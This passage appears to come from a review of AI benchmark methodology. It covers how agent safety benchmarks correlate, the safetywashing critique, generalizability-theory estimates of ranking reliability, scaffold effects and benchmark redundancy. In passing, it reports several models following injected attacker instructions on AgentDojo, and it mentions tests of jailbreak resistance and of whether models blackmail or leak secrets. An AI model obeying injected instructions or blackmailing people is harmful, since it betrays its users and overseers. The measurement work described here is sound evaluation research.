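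For the same 11 models, the published scores give a Spearman correlation of 0.30 between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, −0.32 between AgentHarm and AgentDojo, and −0.63 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. These figures depend heavily on one model, Grok 4.20. Without it, they become 0.06, −0.08 and −0.50. With ten models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.65 to be distinguishable from chance.

### Breadth, noise or incompatible scoring?

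Noise explains part of the disagreement among the four benchmarks. Ten of the 11 models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. AgentHarm used only 50 tasks per model. Apart from Grok 4.20, the models' unsafe rates ranged from 4% to 20%, with standard errors of about 4 points, so chance could account for roughly half of the variance among those models. The remaining disagreement is a sign of breadth if the benchmarks measure separate kinds of safety.

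Although AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the attacker's instructions in every AgentDojo test and in none of the InjecAgent tests. Differences in the attacks could matter, but it is hard to explain such an extreme contrast by saying that the benchmarks measure two separate abilities. Li and colleagues say that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, but that doesn't explain why the same agents ignored the injected instructions in InjecAgent.

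They also point out that the models rank similarly in four of AgentDojo's settings, including banking and travel, with a Kendall's tau of 0.76 to 0.92. This shows that the result is consistent, but a scoring mistake that affected every setting, such as a reversed scale, would produce the same agreement. Reversing AgentDojo's scale would make all three correlations above positive. This doesn't prove there was a mistake, but someone should check the scores before treating the negative correlations as evidence of breadth.

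A later audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence. It tested up to 22 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. The correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Each benchmark had a split-half reliability of at least 0.96, so the disagreement is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of items, though each model ran only once and repeated runs might differ.

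Scoring rules still affect what the rankings mean:

- AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models, had the best safety score, and the score alone can't show whether it refused the tasks or was unable to do them.
- On InjecAgent, only 116 of the same model's 300 outputs were valid. It resisted 32% of attacks among the valid outputs. Over all 300, the figure would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe.
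- R-Judge's main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

There is also some evidence of broad robustness. Wang and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found that resistance to these jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.72 with AgentHarm scores (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97), 0.21 with InjecAgent scores and −0.11 with R-Judge scores. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, so we would expect them to agree more closely with each other than with tests of other behaviour.

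Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores among their first seven models, which looked like a trade-off between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. The correlation disappeared with 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

*DeepSight* (2026), a safety-testing toolkit, reports a similar lack of transfer across dimensions of risk such as deception. Among 14 models, eight came first on at least one dimension and none came first on more than two. But counting winners is a weak test, because closely matched models can swap first place by chance, and these models' overall scores differed by only about 13 points.

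### Safety scores that track general capability

Some safety tests agree closely because they all reward capable models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored the capability of 26 chat models by their position on the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks. This component, a version of the general factor, explained 71% of the variance. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher numbers meant safer behaviour.

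| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Handles typos, paraphrases and distracting text | 0.66 |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
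| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it studied were highly correlated with capability. Such benchmarks make it easy to present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

The results also show that tests labeled "robustness" can measure different things. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and other changes to an older set of language tasks. Its correlation with capability was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the same tasks without the changes, so the changes did little to separate robustness from ordinary skill. Resistance to jailbreaks had a weak negative correlation with capability. Good scores on several tests like AdvGLUE would therefore show mainly that a model was good at language tasks,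 and a reader could not infer from them that it would resist jailbreaks.

A strong negative correlation also counts as overlap. Capability predicts WMDP scores slightly better than TruthfulQA scores, so WMDP adds little to a ranking of these models. WMDP is still hard to use for safetywashing, because making a model more capable usually lowers its score. It would become more informative if some developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their models.

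### Replies to the safetywashing argument

Some of the authors published a summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), on the forum LessWrong. One reader, shash42, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI development more than the tests. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety training would rise together even if neither caused the other. Researchers could also lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with special safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't show causation, but defended them as a starting point for finding safety problems that will remain as models grow.

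Another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation ignores the size of the improvement. If scores on a safety benchmark rise steadily with capability but only from 70% to 72%, nobody can present the gain as a major advance in safety. The variance across models should therefore appear alongside the correlation. adamk agreed that this would be a more natural way to make the point.

Later results support the objection about the choice of models. Wang and colleagues measured models' capability by their general and scientific knowledge, and compared it with how well the models refrained from blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 after they expanded the sample to 40. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. These changes are too uncertain to show a trend, but neither initial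 estimate was a safe basis for a general claim.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between R-Judge and MMLU when they scored R-Judge by average accuracy on safe and unsafe records. The correlation was 0.16 when they scored the same answers on the safe records only.

The choice of capability measure matters too. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, measured capability by ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between those ratings and safety. But Ren and colleagues had counted an earlier version of the ratings as a safety benchmark for alignment with human preferences.

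## What do more tasks add to an agent evaluation?

More tasks make an agent's score less dependent on luck, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark or scaffold, because the new tasks share both. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's ranking of models by less than 0.1. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75.

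### Where the variance in scores comes from

Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Suppose one teacher marks all of a class's essays. Setting more essays evens out the pupils' good and bad days, but if the teacher likes a certain style, pupils who write that way keep their advantage however many essays they write. Only adding more teachers would reduce that advantage.

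For agents, the theory divides the variance in scores among models, tasks, benchmarks, scaffolds and their interactions. An interaction is an advantage that a model has only under certain conditions. Differences that affect every model equally, such as a task's difficulty, cancel out when all models face the same conditions, so only the parts below can change a ranking.

| Part of the variance | Example | What reduces it |
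|---|---|---|
| *MB*, model by benchmark | A model is better at customer service than its general ability suggests | More benchmarks |
| *MS*, model by scaffold | A model works unusually well with one scaffold | More scaffolds |
| *MBS*, all three | A model works well with one scaffold, but only for web browsing | More benchmarks or scaffolds |
| *MT*, model by task | A model happens to know the library that a task uses | More tasks |
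| *E*, chance and everything else | A model passes a task once but would fail the next time | More tasks or scaffolds |

If *M* is the variance of lasting differences between models, and each of *s* scaffolds attempts *t* tasks from each of *b* benchmarks, then

reliability = *M*/(*M* + *MB*/*b* + *MS*/*s* + *MBS*/(*bs*) + *MT*/(*bt*) + *E*/(*bts*))

The number of tasks per benchmark, *t*, appears only in the last two terms. With unlimited tasks, those terms would vanish, but the other three would not change.

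### Two hundred tasks from one benchmark or ten

This example ignores scaffolds and assumes a variance of 1 for models, 0.5 for model by benchmark and 4.79 for the rest. The variances are on the log-odds scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of passing. The 4.79 is made up of 1.5 for model by task and 3.29 (π²/3) for the luck in a single pass or fail, which is always the same on this scale. With *b* benchmarks of *t* tasks each, the formula becomes 1/(1 + 0.5/*b* + 4.79/(*bt*)).

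| Tasks | Total | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from one benchmark | 20 | 0.57 |
| 200 from one benchmark | 200 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited, from one benchmark | – | 0.67 |
| 2 from each of ten benchmarks | 20 | 0.78 |
| 20 from each of ten benchmarks | 200 | 0.93 |

Twenty tasks from ten benchmarks rank the models better than any number of tasks from a single benchmark. This assumes that a model's advantage on one benchmark is unrelated to its advantage on another. If all ten benchmarks tested bug fixing, much of a model's advantage on one would carry over to the others, so they would count as fewer than ten independent benchmarks.

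The right design also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An airline choosing a model for customer service wants the evaluation to reflect a model's special talent for that work. The 0.5 then belongs with the lasting differences, and 200 tasks from one customer-service benchmark have a reliability of 1.5/(1.5 + 4.79/200), or 0.98. The same 200 results are only mediocre evidence about agents' abilities in general.

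### Reliable for systems, less so for models

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. A run is one attempt at a task by a model with a scaffold. About 97% of the runs come from nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that tests agents in a standard way. These runs cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning effort level of a model as a separate model. The other 13 benchmarks come from Harbor-Index.

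The table gives the reliability of rankings on each of the nine. A system is a model with a particular scaffold.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
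| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks reliably rank fixed systems, each a model with its scaffold. A buyer of the whole system wants to measure the scaffold's effects too, so the only errors left are those that more tasks reduce. The benchmarks rank the underlying models much less reliably, and the largest gain in reliability from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers, has only 45 tasks but ranks models most reliably, while Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, has 300 and ranks them least reliably.

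Adding scaffolds would make Online-Mind2Web more reliable. Its ceiling of 0.153 with two scaffolds implies that the model-by-scaffold variance is about 11 times the variance between models. By the formula, the benchmark would need about 33 scaffolds to reach a reliability of 0.75. GAIA, a test of general assistance, would need about 13.

Some of these estimates rest on very little data. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 systems, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two did. This gives little evidence of how much changing the scaffold reorders the models, so the estimates for both benchmarks depend heavily on the study's statistical assumptions. SciCode's high reliability depends partly on the scale used. Every model solved less than 10% of its tasks, and the log-odds scale stretches differences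 between such low scores. The ranking is less reliable when scores are measured in percentages.

Reliability is also lower when the models being compared are close in ability.

A reliable ranking doesn't guarantee a reliable score. Suppose a regulator requires agents to pass 70% of the tasks in a benchmark. A scaffold that adds 10 points to every model leaves the ranking unchanged but can decide which models qualify. An easy set of tasks can do the same. Adding tasks reduces the risk of an easy set but not the effect of the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that the reliability of scores was close to zero on several.

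### What pooling benchmarks can achieve

The increase from 0.44 to 0.75 is a projection from a statistical model of all nine benchmarks together. Its average estimates of the standard deviation are 0.78 for models, 0.52 for model by benchmark, 0.36 for model by scaffold and 0.55 for model by benchmark by scaffold. Squaring these and putting them into the formula with unlimited tasks gives approximate ceilings for other designs.

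| Benchmarks | Reliability with one scaffold | Reliability with two scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 54 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The first few benchmarks help most. After about a dozen, adding a second scaffold improves the ranking more than adding 42 more benchmarks would. But the size of that improvement is very uncertain, because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The 95% interval for the model-by-scaffold standard deviation runs from 0.05 to 0.61. Over that range, with the other estimates held fixed, the ceiling for nine benchmarks and one scaffold would be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.90.

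Pooling could also save money, since an evaluator would need fewer tasks from each benchmark. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that running 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and give a reliability of about 0.71. When they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the model rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. The top model matched the full ranking's in 83% of draws, and in 99% with 30 tasks per benchmark.

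The benefit of adding benchmarks also depends on which ones the evaluator adds. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pool's estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark, mostly because one of its scaffolds separates the models well. A noisy benchmark would have added much less reliability.

As further evidence for diversity, Hardy and colleagues compared their model estimates with four outside benchmarks. The estimates had an average Kendall's tau of 0.79 with those benchmarks, against 0.46 for a simple average of each model's scores. This is weak evidence for pooling, because both rankings already draw on several benchmarks. The estimates more likely did better because they adjust for different models having run on different benchmarks and scaffolds. Three of the four comparisons also included only six or seven models.

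### Harbor's overlapping benchmarks

Shi and colleagues found heavy overlap among the 54 benchmarks in the Harbor study, which is consistent with the advice to pool benchmarks. In the table above, going from one benchmark to 12 raises the one-scaffold ceiling by 0.31, while going from 12 to 54 raises it by only 0.04. In the Harbor study, 12 benchmarks were also enough to approximate the rest.

Shi and colleagues chose the 12 by starting with the benchmark least correlated with the rest, then repeatedly adding the one least like those already chosen. This rule, like others that reward low correlations, can favour noisy tests. They started with CodePDE, which has only five tasks, and also chose SLDBench, which has eight.

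A benchmark can add a lot to a suite even if most of its tasks add little. ResearchCodeBench, which asks agents to write code that implements ideas from research papers, is an example. When half of the scores in the matrix were hidden and predicted from the rest, its typical error was 22 percentage points, the largest of any benchmark. Yet scores on its tasks mostly varied together, with one component explaining 78% of their variance. The benchmark is therefore worth including, though evaluators who only want to rank models have little reason to run all 212 tasks.

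Shi and colleagues also found that three tasks per benchmark nearly recovered the full ranking of the 16 systems, with an average correlation of 0.923. They picked the three tasks that best matched the benchmark's overall score and tested them on the same 16 systems. With a hundred tasks to choose from, some will match the overall ranking partly by luck, so three tasks chosen this way would probably do worse on new systems. For SWE-bench Verified, the best three tasks had a correlation of 0.973 with the full ranking, and the best ten had 0.964.

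The models behind these systems also range from the small GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a few tasks are enough to tell such different models apart. A fairer test would be to choose the tasks using two companies' models and check them on the third company's models.

### How much does the scaffold matter?

The two studies seem to disagree about how much scaffolds matter. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model matters much more, because the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that changing the scaffold can change which model ranks first. The expected agreement between model rankings from two scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

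Both can be right, because they measure different things. Shi and colleagues compared average effects, using a statistical model with no term for how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold. Suppose one scaffold adds 5 points to model A's score and takes 5 from model B's, while another does the reverse. Both scaffolds have an average effect of zero, yet switching between them changes the gap between A and B by 20 points.

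The 5.2 also depends on the weakest models. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty and scaffold, the eight models' scores spanned 45 percentage points, while the four scaffolds spanned 9. Among the five strongest models, the range was 11 points, so for someone choosing between leading models, the scaffold matters about as much as the model.

Harbor's data contain signs of a scaffold effect. Each model ran with Terminus-2, which works with any company's models, and with a scaffold from its own developer, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The second-largest component, with 10.1% of the variance, completely separated the Terminus-2 systems from the others.

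Later results on Harbor-Index show how this could mislead a buyer. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of the tasks with Codex and 19.5% with Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.7% with Claude Code and 15.9% with Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 scores higher when both models use Terminus-2 or both use their developers' scaffolds. But a leaderboard that paired GPT-5.5 with Terminus-2 and Claude with Claude Code would put Claude ahead by one task out of 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

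The studies also use different kinds of scaffold. Harbor's four are all general-purpose, while the Princeton leaderboard usually compares a general scaffold with one built for the benchmark, so we would expect larger differences there. Hardy and colleagues also estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A new scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves even if its total score stays the same.

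### Many tasks from few sources

Agent tasks take a lot of effort to set up because they need working software, data and a way to check results. Developers often save work by drawing many tasks from one source.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Sources | Tasks per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | 463 | 1 code repository | 463 |
| KUMO | 5,300 | 106 game scenarios | 50 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 code repositories | 42 |
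| ResearchCodeBench | 212 | 20 papers | 11 |
| FeatureBench | 200 | 24 code repositories | 8 |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 188 software projects | 8 |
| BIX-Bench | 205 | 61 data-analysis notebooks | 3 |

The figures for SWE-bench Verified come from Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, and the others from Shi and colleagues. The 12 repositories are not equally represented. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) counts 95 tasks in three of them, which leaves 405 for the other nine.

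Qiu found only a weak correlation within SWE-bench Verified's repositories, typically 0.03, but even this reduces precision when each repository supplies so many tasks. With 12 repositories supplying equal numbers of tasks, the design effect would be about 2.2, so the 500 tasks would give the precision of about 225 independent ones. Adding 500 tasks from the same repositories would raise this to only about 290, and no number of additional tasks from them could raise it above 400. If the 500 new tasks came from 12 other repositories instead, the effective sample size would double to about 450.

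These figures concern the precision of one agent's score, unlike the benchmark's effective dimensionality of 7.9, which concerns differences between agents.

Adding repositories to a benchmark still leaves it narrow if all its tasks are of one kind. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes SWE-bench Verified as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar open-source code. In METR's sample, the reference solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average. A model that is unusually good at small fixes would keep that advantage however many similar tasks were added.

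Mistakes that many tasks share don't average out either. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of them tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also warns that models may have seen the solutions during training, since the code is public. Memorised solutions would give a model an advantage on this benchmark but not elsewhere, and adding tasks from the same public repositories could preserve that advantage.

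### Environments built around a task

The files that an agent receives can also affect its score. Many workplace benchmarks give the agent only documents that an expert selected for the task, whereas an employee has to find the relevant ones among everything the company stores. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured the difference using records from a real pharmaceutical company, rewritten to hide its identity.

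Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on real events at the company, such as auditing a change of supplier. Each expert then independently chose the files that an agent would need for each task, typically nine. Agents worked either from one of these selections or from every file that the relevant employee could see, which was 775 files for some tasks. Three agents attempted each task eight times, four with the employee's files and two with each expert's selection. The researchers scored these 192 runs on a total of 72 criteria.

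| | Expert's selection | All the employee's files |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed when it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |

The agents did better with the experts' files mainly because they found the evidence more often. Once they had read it, they did about equally well in both conditions. Experts who select the files remove much of the searching from the job, and a hundred more tasks built the same way would still not test that part of the job. The 95% interval for the difference in pass rate is wide, from 1.0 to 15.6 points, because there were only eight tasks, all from one company.

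The choice of files may also affect comparisons between agents. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the employee's files, but by only 7.7 with the files the experts selected. Hua and Lian suggest that much of Claude's lead came from being better at finding evidence. This explanation is plausible, but the change in the gap could be due to chance, even if we treat every criterion result as independent.

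They also found that switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed a task's pass rate by an average of 6.6 points, and they concluded that benchmarks should test the effect of changing who builds the environment. The evidence for this effect is weak. Each pass rate is based on an average of 54 results (nine criteria, three agents and two runs). If those results were independent, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 6.5 points. The pass rates also differed by at least 1.2 points on every task, including the three of the eight for which the experts chose identical files. More runs with each selection would show how much of the difference comes from the experts' choices.

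## How does redundancy distort rankings, and which tests can be dropped?

When a suite averages its benchmarks with equal weight, an ability that two of them measure counts twice. In the physical-AI audit, merging two pairs of near-duplicates moved 22 of 51 models by three or more places. Someone who only wants to rank models can usually drop one benchmark from each such pair, and often most of the items within a benchmark. A test for a rare failure can be worth keeping even if nearly every model passes it. It adds almost nothing to the ranking, but it may be the only test that detects a dangerous model.

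### Counting an ability twice

Suppose a suite has two uncorrelated tests, A and B, with equal variance. Their average correlates with each at 1/√2, or about 0.71, so each test accounts for half of the average's variance. If an exact copy of A is added, the average of the three tests correlates with A at 2/√5 and with B at 1/√5. A now accounts for 80% of the variance and B for 20%, even though nobody chose to give A more weight.

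In the physical-AI audit, two of the 12 benchmarks test pointing, so pointing gets twice the weight of, say, spatial reasoning over video in an average score. The imbalance is larger if the average uses raw scores, because benchmarks on which models differ widely affect the ranking more. The pointing scores have standard deviations of 18 and 20 points, compared with an average of under 10 for the other ten benchmarks.

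Navasardyan and Davtyan averaged the two scores in each of their two substitute pairs (the pointing tests, and EmbSpatial with CV-Bench), leaving ten columns, and ranked the models again. Two robotics models fell the furthest, MiMo-Embodied-7B by nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by eight. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight.

Any change to the suite would cause some of this movement. Merging two pairs of benchmarks that are not substitutes and counting how many models move would be a useful comparison, but the audit doesn't include it. Navasardyan and Davtyan also don't claim that the new ranking is the correct one. A company whose robots mostly pick things up might want pointing to count twice, but it should choose that weight deliberately.

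### How fragile is first place?

Sha and Zhao ran similar tests on the six benchmarks and 4,576 models of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They removed MMLU-Pro, which gives almost the same ranking as BBH. Fewer than 3% of model pairs changed order (Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.946), but the top model fell to fourth place.

They also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks and counted how often the leader changed. The first column below shows how far a benchmark's weight typically fell from an equal share of 16.7%.

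| Typical departure from equal weight | Trials with a new leader |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 7 points | 19% |
| 14 points | 38% |
| 29 points | 63% |

In the 38% case, 23 different models came first at least once. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics, so any weights that favoured mathematics would put it at a disadvantage.

The leader changes with the weights because the benchmarks disagree and the top models have similar averages. Sha and Zhao attribute this fragility to redundancy, but six identical benchmarks would produce the same ranking under any weights. Redundancy does make the real weights hard to see, since a reader of the leaderboard would not guess that BBH and MMLU-Pro together give one ranking a third of the total weight.

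Sha and Zhao also searched for the four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking. The best set was IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro, with a tau of 0.943, while the worst set of four reached 0.764. The best set includes both near-duplicates, which makes sense because the full ranking counts their shared signal twice, and a subset that closely matches it has to do the same. An evaluator who thinks the original weights are wrong therefore shouldn't choose a subset by how well it matches the original ranking.

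### What an average can represent

Suppose two tests have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, and a composite score gives them positive weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Its correlation with the first test is

(*w*₁ + *w*₂ρ)/√(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂ρ)

Raising *w*₁ brings the composite closer to the first test and takes it further from the second. The lower of the two correlations is therefore highest when the weights are equal. Setting both weights to 1 gives (1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ), which simplifies to

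√((1 + ρ)/2)

Geometrically, the tests are two arrows separated by an angle whose cosine is ρ. The fairest compromise lies halfway between them, and the formula gives the cosine of half that angle.

| Correlation between the two tests | Best correlation a composite can have with both |
|---|---|
| 0.96 (BBH and MMLU-Pro) | 0.99 |
| 0.50 (MATH and MuSR, all 4,576 models) | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.64 (MATH and MuSR, 188 models) | 0.42 |

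The limits are approximate because the formula is exact for Pearson correlations and these are Spearman correlations. In the sample of 188 well-known models, even the best composite would share only about 18% of its variance with either MATH or MuSR.

The same algebra works for larger suites. If every pair of *k* tests correlates at *r*, their average correlates with each test at √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*). With six tests, this correlation is 0.91 if *r* is 0.8 but only 0.41 if the tests are uncorrelated. As a suite becomes more diverse, its average can therefore become less informative about any one test. Publishing the separate scores avoids this problem.

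### Does diversity make rankings unstable?

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, argue that a multi-task benchmark can't be both diverse and stable. They measure diversity as 1 minus Kendall's *W*, so it is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

For benchmarks that average scores, they measure instability by replacing some of each task's correct answers with random ones. They call this an irrelevant change because it preserves the order of the models on each task. They then search for the combination of replacements across tasks that changes the overall ranking most. The table gives results for three language benchmarks.

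| Benchmark | Diversity | Model pairs that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Across the seven benchmarks of this kind, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that changed order and at 0.77 with the largest move.

Much of this trade-off follows from the definitions. If a task keeps 10% of its correct answers, the differences between models on that task shrink to a tenth, which has the same effect as cutting the task's weight to a tenth. The test therefore measures how far the worst possible reweighting can change the ranking, with some weights cut to 1% or less. Reweighting can't reorder models if the tasks agree, and it can reorder them more when the tasks disagree more. A change of weights is also relevant to someone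 who chose the weights for a reason.

When every task on the Open LLM Leaderboard had to keep at least half of its weight, the worst reweighting reversed the order of 13% of model pairs and moved one model by 45% of the length of the list. These figures come from the top 100 models out of thousands, which are easier to reorder than the full range because their scores are closer together.

Other benchmarks rank models by how often each one beats the others. Adding a weak model to such a benchmark can change the order of the stronger ones. In this example, adapted from Zhang and Hardt, a benchmark ranks models A, B and C on nine tasks, and then model D is added.

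| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D joins, A and B have ten wins each and C has seven. Afterwards, B leads A by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of A and B is unchanged on every task. B takes the lead because it beats D on every task, while A loses to D on three.

Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem shows that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always give a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant candidates and avoid letting one voter decide everything. Zhang and Hardt tested 11 benchmarks that count wins and found a weaker correlation between diversity and instability, at 0.61 and 0.50 on their two measures. In more than half of these benchmarks, adding weaker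 models could move a top model by at least half the length of the list. However, the list contains only the top fifth of the models. For seven of the benchmarks, that is about five models, so half the list is two places.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) replies that Arrow's theorem assumes any combination of rankings is possible, whereas real scores have structure. The paper compares every pair of models in HELM MMLU by majority vote across measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length, separately for each of 57 subjects. For the formal logic subject, a majority of measures ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. At least one such cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects.

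Cycles can't occur if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be placed along one line, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure has a peak somewhere on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. An accuracy measure might peak at the large end and a speed measure at the small end. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the rankings were single-peaked for every subject. Diverse measures can therefore produce a consistent ranking if their disagreements follow this pattern.

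Majority voting doesn't solve double counting, however. If two of three voters are duplicates, they decide every vote and the third has no influence. An average would give it a third of the weight.

### Choosing benchmarks one at a time

Greedy selection builds a small suite by repeatedly adding whichever benchmark contributes most to those already chosen. Navasardyan and Davtyan score each candidate by

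utility = spread × (1 − *R*²)

Here *R*² is the share of the candidate's variance that the chosen benchmarks explain. Spread is the Gini coefficient, which is half the average gap between two models' scores, divided by the average score. The product is large only when a benchmark both separates models and measures something the chosen benchmarks don't.

| Step | Benchmark | Spread | *R*² | Utility | Cumulative share |
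|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RefSpatial-Bench | 0.343 | 0 | 0.343 | 38.8% |
| 2 | MindCube | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 54.6% |
| 3 | VSI-Bench | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.114 | 67.5% |
| 4 | BLINK | 0.106 | 0.087 | 0.097 | 78.5% |
| 5 | Where2Place | 0.265 | 0.783 | 0.058 | 85.0% |
| 12 | CV-Bench | 0.039 | 0.895 | 0.004 | 100% |

Where2Place has the second-largest spread but ranks fifth because RefSpatial-Bench already covers most of what it measures. The researchers stopped at four benchmarks, which account for 78.5% of the total utility and cover pointing, combining several views of a scene, video, and comparing images. When they forced a different benchmark into first place, at least three of the four were still in the final set.

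The 78.5% is a share of this utility, not of the information in the suite, and it doesn't measure how closely four benchmarks reproduce the ranking from all 12. Overfitting also makes the later benchmarks look more redundant than they are. At the last step, which uses 27 models, even 11 columns of random numbers would on average explain about 42% of the twelfth benchmark's variance.

A more serious weakness is that the Gini coefficient favours hard benchmarks, since it divides by the average score. If we record the same results as error rates, the gaps between models stay the same but the averages change. RefSpatial-Bench's spread falls from 0.34 to 0.15, while CV-Bench's rises from 0.04 to 0.17. SAT, a test of reasoning about moving scenes, would then be the first choice, with a spread of 0.21. The choice of tests shouldn't depend on whether we count successes or failures. The standard deviation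 would be the same either way, but Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that they didn't try other measures of spread.

### Selecting for coverage

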